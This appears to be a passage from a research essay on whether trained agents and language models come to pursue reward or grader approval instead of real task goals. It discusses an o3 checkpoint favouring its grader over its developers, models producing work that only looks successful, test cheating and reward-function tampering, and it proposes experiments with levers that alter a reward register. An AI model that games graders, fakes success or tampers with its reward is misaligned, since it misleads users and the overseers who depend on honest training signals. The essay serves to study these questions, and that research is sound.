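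*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, another LessWrong post, makes a good case for the habit explanation by distinguishing "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author finds it easy to get Claude Opus to agree that a user dislikes work that only looks successful, but nearly impossible to get it to stop producing such work. A reflex would continue despite this knowledge, whereas a model that wanted to please the user, or even to please a gullible judge of the user's satisfaction, would change its behavior.

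These are one person's observations, and one of the metagaming researchers replied that models often cheat in everyday coding too. The researcher also pointed to the experiments with invented documents, whose results the habit explanation explains poorly. If a model wrote list comprehensions only out of habit, reading that its grader liked loops would not make it switch to loops. The post's author accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but maintains that their behavior depends on the context.

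Another commenter suggested why it might. A model can guess what a crude grader checks and aim for that. Guessing is harder when the grader applies many criteria to a realistic task, so the easiest way to a high score may be to do what the user wants. This fits Anthropic's finding that awareness aimed at exploiting the grader was concentrated in certain training tasks.

The persona explanation is based on how cheating spreads to other behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which rewarding a model for unintended behavior led to misaligned behavior of other kinds. Wording the training prompts to bring the intended behavior closer to the rewarded behavior partly prevented this. Both results make sense if the model was inferring what sort of character it was, because doing what the prompt permits is not cheating. Højmark and colleagues instead interpret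 the spread as a sign that the model has begun to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives the persona explanation some direct support. It describes a version of GPT-4o, also purpose-built, that was trained on examples of cheating on coding tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers on the study's main measure, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model.

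Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case in which the o3 checkpoints took on a misaligned persona, and the checkpoints showed no misaligned behavior on a subset of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Successful cheating was also very rare in that part of o3's training. The checkpoints still became more attentive to what graders reward, so neither a misaligned persona nor a history of successful cheating seems necessary for this change.

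The late o3 checkpoint is therefore best described as pursuing approval, mainly in settings that resemble training. A mixture of reflex and concern for the grader's approval seems a more likely explanation for the presentation habits of Anthropic's model.

A model might pursue a high score for its own sake, or to avoid retraining so that it can pursue another aim later, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. One commenter on the number test argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not take such obvious bait, since doing so would reveal its misalignment. A researcher replied that the model had no reason to expect bad consequences from taking the bait, because its training up to then had hardly penalized misbehavior. Asking the model directly doesn't settle the matter either, because the late checkpoint reasons at length about what the question is really testing.

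An experimenter could use the invented documents to test this by teaching one copy of the model that its scores are recorded but never affect training, and another that its scores determine how its weights change. If the model wants approval for its own sake, both copies should try equally hard to satisfy the grader. If it seeks approval to protect itself from retraining, the first copy should stop trying.

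## Whether these tests can separate world features from the reward signal

A separation test can show that an agent prefers one thing to another only if the agent could pursue both. The late o3 checkpoint could side with its grader or with OpenAI's leaders, but a CoinRun agent could only choose among features of the game. The table compares the main cases on this point. In the DoorKey case, Metoyer (2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving*) gave maze agents a button that reset the internal "needs" used to calculate part of their reward.

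| Case | What the agent observed | What the test pulled apart | Could it pursue a reward correlate instead? | What it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Screen image | Coin and right-hand end | No | Right-hand end |
| Cheese maze | Image of the maze | Cheese and top-right corner | No | Both, depending on the maze |
| Keys and chests | Image of the maze and inventory | Spare keys and unopened chests | No, the inventory showed keys | Keys, sometimes pictures of keys |
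| Coloured shapes | Image of the maze | Colour and shape | No | Colour in some mazes, shape in others |
| Amidar | Screen with the score | Displayed score and state of the game | Not separately from earning points | Used the score as information |
| Slot machines | Its past actions and rewards | Nothing | Not separately from the payout | Used reward as information |
| Anti-expert | Surroundings, partner and past rewards | Partner and reward | Yes, by leaving the partner | Partner |
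| REALab | Camera view and register reading | Apples and the reading | Yes | The blocks that held the reading |
| DoorKey with a reset button | Part of the maze and its own needs | Solving the maze and resetting the needs | Yes | Neither reliably |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Text | Wishes of the grader and of OpenAI's leaders | Yes, the grader's approval | Mostly the grader |

In six of the ten cases, the agent had no way to pursue a reward correlate apart from the thing it normally accompanied.

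### The argument from the record

Someone who thinks that agents learn to value the outside world could argue as follows:

1. When experimenters separated two features, the agents followed places, colours, shapes and keys.
2. Nothing in these tasks required the agents to represent reward.
3. Therefore, the motivation that deep reinforcement learning produces attaches to features of the world.

The claim about places, colours, shapes and keys is accurate for the first four cases in the table, but those games offered nothing else to follow. Suppose one hypothesis is that a CoinRun agent wants to reach the right-hand end, and another is that it wants reward and expects to find it there. Bayes' rule shows how much a test should change the odds between them:

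new odds = old odds × P(behavior | world goal) / P(behavior | reward goal)

If the world-goal and reward-goal hypotheses both predict that the agent will run right in 95% of levels, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds stay the same however many levels the agent plays. Now suppose each level also contains a lever that raises the reward signal. An agent with a reward goal might pull it in 90% of levels, and an agent with a world goal in 5%. Each level in which the agent ignores the lever would multiply the odds in favour of the world goal by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5.

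The CoinRun agent is still unlikely to have reward as its goal, because its frozen network receives no reward input and has little from which to form a concept of reward. But this argument is based on the agent's design and doesn't depend on the results of the tests that moved the coin.

The results are mixed in the tests where the agent could pursue a reward correlate. The REALab agent moved the blocks, perhaps only out of habit, and the late o3 checkpoint sided with its grader. The agent paired with the anti-expert followed it into penalties, even though the agent could observe them. This is the best evidence in the table for the argument.

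The small game agents with frozen weights did not need to represent reward, but the slot-machine networks did, since their performance fell to chance without their reward input. Even when a network doesn't need to represent reward, it can still do so. Treating lack of need as evidence that something isn't represented would also count against some of the external features, since a policy that runs right doesn't need to represent the right-hand wall.

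An agent can follow an external feature without valuing the world. The keys-and-chests agent chased pictures of keys, and the Minecraft agent VPT punched a villager that looked like a tree trunk. These agents may have been pursuing patterns in their input, regardless of what produced them. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the agent enough experience to tell an object from a convincing picture of it, then let it choose between them.

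### A button that resets the agent's needs

Metoyer's experiment seems to provide what the coin and cheese tests lacked, since the agent could both see and alter something that determined its reward. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer added three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows over time until the agent relieves it. The agent receives the three numbers as input, and earns extra reward whenever their combined drive D falls:

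D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent can't earn more than 0.75 this way, however often it presses the reset button. Solving the maze brings a separate reward. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal.

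With the free button, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the maze, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents' choices were close to random, so this drop may not reflect a preference for satisfied needs over the task. The median entropy of their policies, which measures how evenly they spread their choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, close to the maximum of 1.946 for seven actions. An agent acting at random would press the button on 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 27% and 19% when the needs grew faster. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, and considers this safer than saying they learned to tamper.

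A likely reason is that random presses remove almost all of the reward for making progress. Opening the door while that need is at 0.5 earns 0.25. But at the slower growth rate of 1/160 per step, the need reaches only 0.044 seven steps after a press, so opening the door then earns about 0.002.

In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used a search algorithm to choose the needs and their weights. A reset button lowered the average success rate during training from 83% to 14%. The follow-up describes the earlier agents as having learned to press the button, but they pressed it more often than chance only when the needs grew quickly.

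The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning than about values. A test of values must first show that the agent can solve the task with the button within reach. A small penalty for pressing the button might help, since a penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in all 20 runs.

### Why a goal might attach to the feedback mechanism

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) gives a general account of which goals training produces. Its main heuristic is that, all else equal, the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it. An unwanted goal can correlate with reward because the designers consistently reward the wrong thing, as when supervisors with false beliefs reward an answer for being convincing. It can also do so because some feature of the environment happens to accompany reward,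 as the keys did.

An agent can also learn a goal that concerns the machinery that delivers reward, such as maximizing the number a supervisor records. Ngo and colleagues call this "fixation on feedback mechanisms". It can arise even when the reward function is well chosen, because interfering with the machinery can bring high reward under any reward function.

More varied training weakens accidental correlations with reward, but it can't weaken the correlation between reward and the number that reaches the training program, because that number is the reward. If 2% of coins are misplaced, the right-hand end coincides with reward in about 98% of levels. If the coin sensor also fails once in 1,000 levels, the coin coincides with reward in 99.9% of levels. The number matches the reward in 100%. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about language models. A model that correctly anticipates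 its grader scores well on any new training task, so adding tasks may not produce any behavior that training would penalize.

The qualifier "all else equal" matters because some goals are much easier to learn than others. The CoinRun agent could see the wall but not the reward signal, and repeating the dish's position in the mouse agent's input made the dish a more likely goal. The signal is more consistent with the training rewards, but a feature the agent can observe is usually easier to learn. The signal could become a more likely goal once a network can observe its reward or has been trained on text about how training works.

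### Small agents and advanced agents

Cohen and colleagues would not expect the CoinRun agent to pursue its reward signal, because their argument applies only to an advanced agent "with a learned goal planning in an unknown environment".

In the interview on Hear This Idea, Cohen described goal misgeneralization as a failure of open-mindedness. If an agent has always found a star on the right and then enters a level where the star is on the left, it should try whichever target seems more plausible, the star or the right side, see whether reward follows and adjust. Cohen acknowledged that agents in some of these experiments can't do this because they no longer see their reward. But he expects agents that become certain of one of two indistinguishable hypotheses to be less capable. If he is right, better agents would stop running past the coin, and we can infer little about what they would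 pursue from agents that do.

Cohen gives another reason to expect proxies to disappear, even though evolution left people with goals other than having descendants. Evolution can correct a proxy only after it fails in real lives, and it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world can simulate situations in which a proxy fails and train on them in advance. Cohen also doubts that an agent could obtain far more reward than any person could unless the agent was trying to obtain reward.

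In policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a network is detecting cheese and moving toward it when reward arrives, training strengthens cheese-seeking. Turner argued in 2022 that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the agent knows nothing about reward. Small agents trained from scratch know nothing about reward throughout training, so their pursuit of places and objects is relevant evidence about what agents learn to value. They are also practical to study. Brown and Young chose a toy setting for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* because a theory of how training shapes goals requires experiments that vary the training systematically.

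Turner has since withdrawn the argument about timing for language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he writes that he had not appreciated that these models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will pursue reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that this won't arise spontaneously.

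Turner's main evidence is that language models rarely alter the reward itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is exploiting a loophole in the task, not changing the recorded score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly reserves the term "wireheading" for manipulating the measurement process. Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. Metoyer cites the same experiment as evidence that models can generalize to tampering. Both descriptions are accurate, but a low rate of tampering doesn't show why the model usually left the reward alone. It may not have cared about the recorded reward, or it may not have considered changing it.

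Readers of Turner's essay disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense that is closer to reward than to what people intend, and that can include tampering with tests. The same reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit the reward itself. Another pointed out that a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that models that keep learning after release probably will have one.

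Much of the disagreement comes from discussing different agents. The experiments with small agents help show which feature training selects from those a network can easily detect, but they reveal little about a network that can also represent the process that rewards it. Restricting the claim to policy-gradient training doesn't solve this problem, because such training can produce networks that learn from reward while their weights are frozen, as some of the slot-machine networks did. The o3 results, which come from one training run, suggest that a network that can represent its grader may come to pursue the grader's approval.

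### A planning agent with a lever

A more decisive test needs an agent that plans, a reward channel the agent can see and alter, and a situation where it must choose between altering that channel and achieving the goal in the world. PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues use as an example, is a suitable kind of planner. It learns one model of how its actions change the situation and another of how much reward each situation brings. It then simulates many sequences of actions and chooses those with the highest predicted reward, so what it pursues depends on what the reward model has learned.

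In training, the agent would collect baskets of 1 to 40 apples. A register would record the number of apples in each basket and send it to the training program as the reward, and a display would show the same number. The agent would also practise with levers that change similar registers unconnected to its reward, so it could predict what a lever does. It would never alter its own register during training. This would avoid the problem in REALab, where training rewarded the agent for tampering. Two reward models would fit everything the agent had experienced, one that counts apples and one that reads the register.

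The experimenter would then stop all learning and offer a basket of four apples that is disconnected from the register, or a lever that sets the register to L. Both are the same distance away. If the agent gives probability p to the signal reading and weighs the two readings accordingly, the options are worth

lever: pL

basket: 4(1 − p)

These are equal when p = 4/(L + 4). An agent that switches to the lever when L reaches 10 gives the signal reading a probability of about 29%, and one that switches at 36 gives it 10%. The switching point would therefore measure how strongly the agent is biased toward the world-state reading. Cohen's argument requires that this bias not be overwhelming. Because training includes baskets of up to 40 apples, a reading of 36 is not unfamiliar in itself.

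In a second stage, the agent would see the reward after each choice and could learn from it. Suppose L is 10, p is 0.1 and 50 choices remain. Trying the lever once lowers the expected reward for that choice by 2.6, from 3.6 to 1. But if the signal reading is correct, the agent can earn 10 instead of 0 on each of the other 49 choices, so the expected benefit is 0.1 × 490 = 49. A patient planner that wants reward should therefore try the lever even if it thinks the signal reading is unlikely. An agent that wants apples has no reason to keep pulling the lever, whatever the register shows.

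| What the agent does | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Takes the apples at every value of L, and still does so after seeing the lever work | Its goal is attached to the apples, contrary to what Cohen's argument predicts for a sufficiently advanced agent |
| Takes the apples at first, then keeps pulling the lever after seeing it work | Training left its goal open, and the new evidence settled it in favour of the signal |
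| Pulls the lever from the start, and changes levers when the experimenter swaps their effects | Its goal was already attached to the register or the display |
| Keeps pulling the same lever after the swap | It has a habit or is attracted to the lever itself |
| Chooses at about the rate of a random policy | Nothing about its goal, since it may not have learned the task |

The second row would be unsurprising for PlaNet, because its programmers built it to maximize predicted reward. The first stage would still show which reward model it had learned. The second stage would be more informative with a network that had learned to plan without a built-in planner, as the Sokoban agents did, and that also received its reward as an input. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with networks of increasing ability, since Cohen's prediction applies only above some level of competence. It would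 support Cohen's view if weaker planners chose the apples and stronger ones chose the lever, and Turner's if they all chose the apples.

An agent that prefers the lever might want the display to show a high number or the register to hold one. Giving the display and the register separate levers would distinguish these goals. This requires a precise account of how reward reaches the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) provides one with causal diagrams. Without such an account, people can disagree about what counts as tampering. One reader of Turner's essay mentioned an AI that was told to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer. That reader saw this as close to tampering with reward, while another considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera.

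A language model could face the choice more directly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers openly give a model control of its weights and training process inside an isolated system and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if the developers then won't release it. But the model may not believe the offer, since the developers could stop it partway and train it to behave differently. They could try to earn its trust by building a reputation for honesty. If they instead train the model to pass such tests, it may learn only to doubt that the offer is real.
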